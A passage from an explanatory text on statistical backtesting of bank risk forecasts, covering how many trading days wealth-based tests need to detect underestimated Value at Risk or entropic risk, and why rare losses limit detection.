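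| Forecast as a share of the true value | Normal losses | Heavier-tailed losses (Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 100 |
| 70% | 147 | 465 |
| 80% | 384 | 1,371 |
| 90% | 1,708 | More than 6,000 |

Six thousand trading days is about 24 years. These numbers don't carry over to the entropic measure, because its statistic responds to every profit and loss, not just to losses beyond the forecast Value at Risk.

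How the stake is learned also matters. In one simulation, volatility rose and fell in a regular cycle while the forecasts stayed constant. The wealth passed 3.5 in 36 per cent of runs when the stakes were based on all past days, and in 65 per cent when they were based on the last 50 days.

Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that no number of days guarantees detection for every loss distribution, because a bank's risk may come from a loss too rare to appear during the test. The entropic test has the same limitation. If a bank forecasts 0 for the rare loss of 100, the statistic with γ = 0.1 equals 1 on every day without the loss and about 22,000 on the day it occurs. Even a stake of 1 per cent raises the wealth from 1 to about 221 that day, so the test rejects the forecast. But the wealth stays at 1 until then, and the probability of seeing the loss reaches 80 per cent only after 1,609 days.
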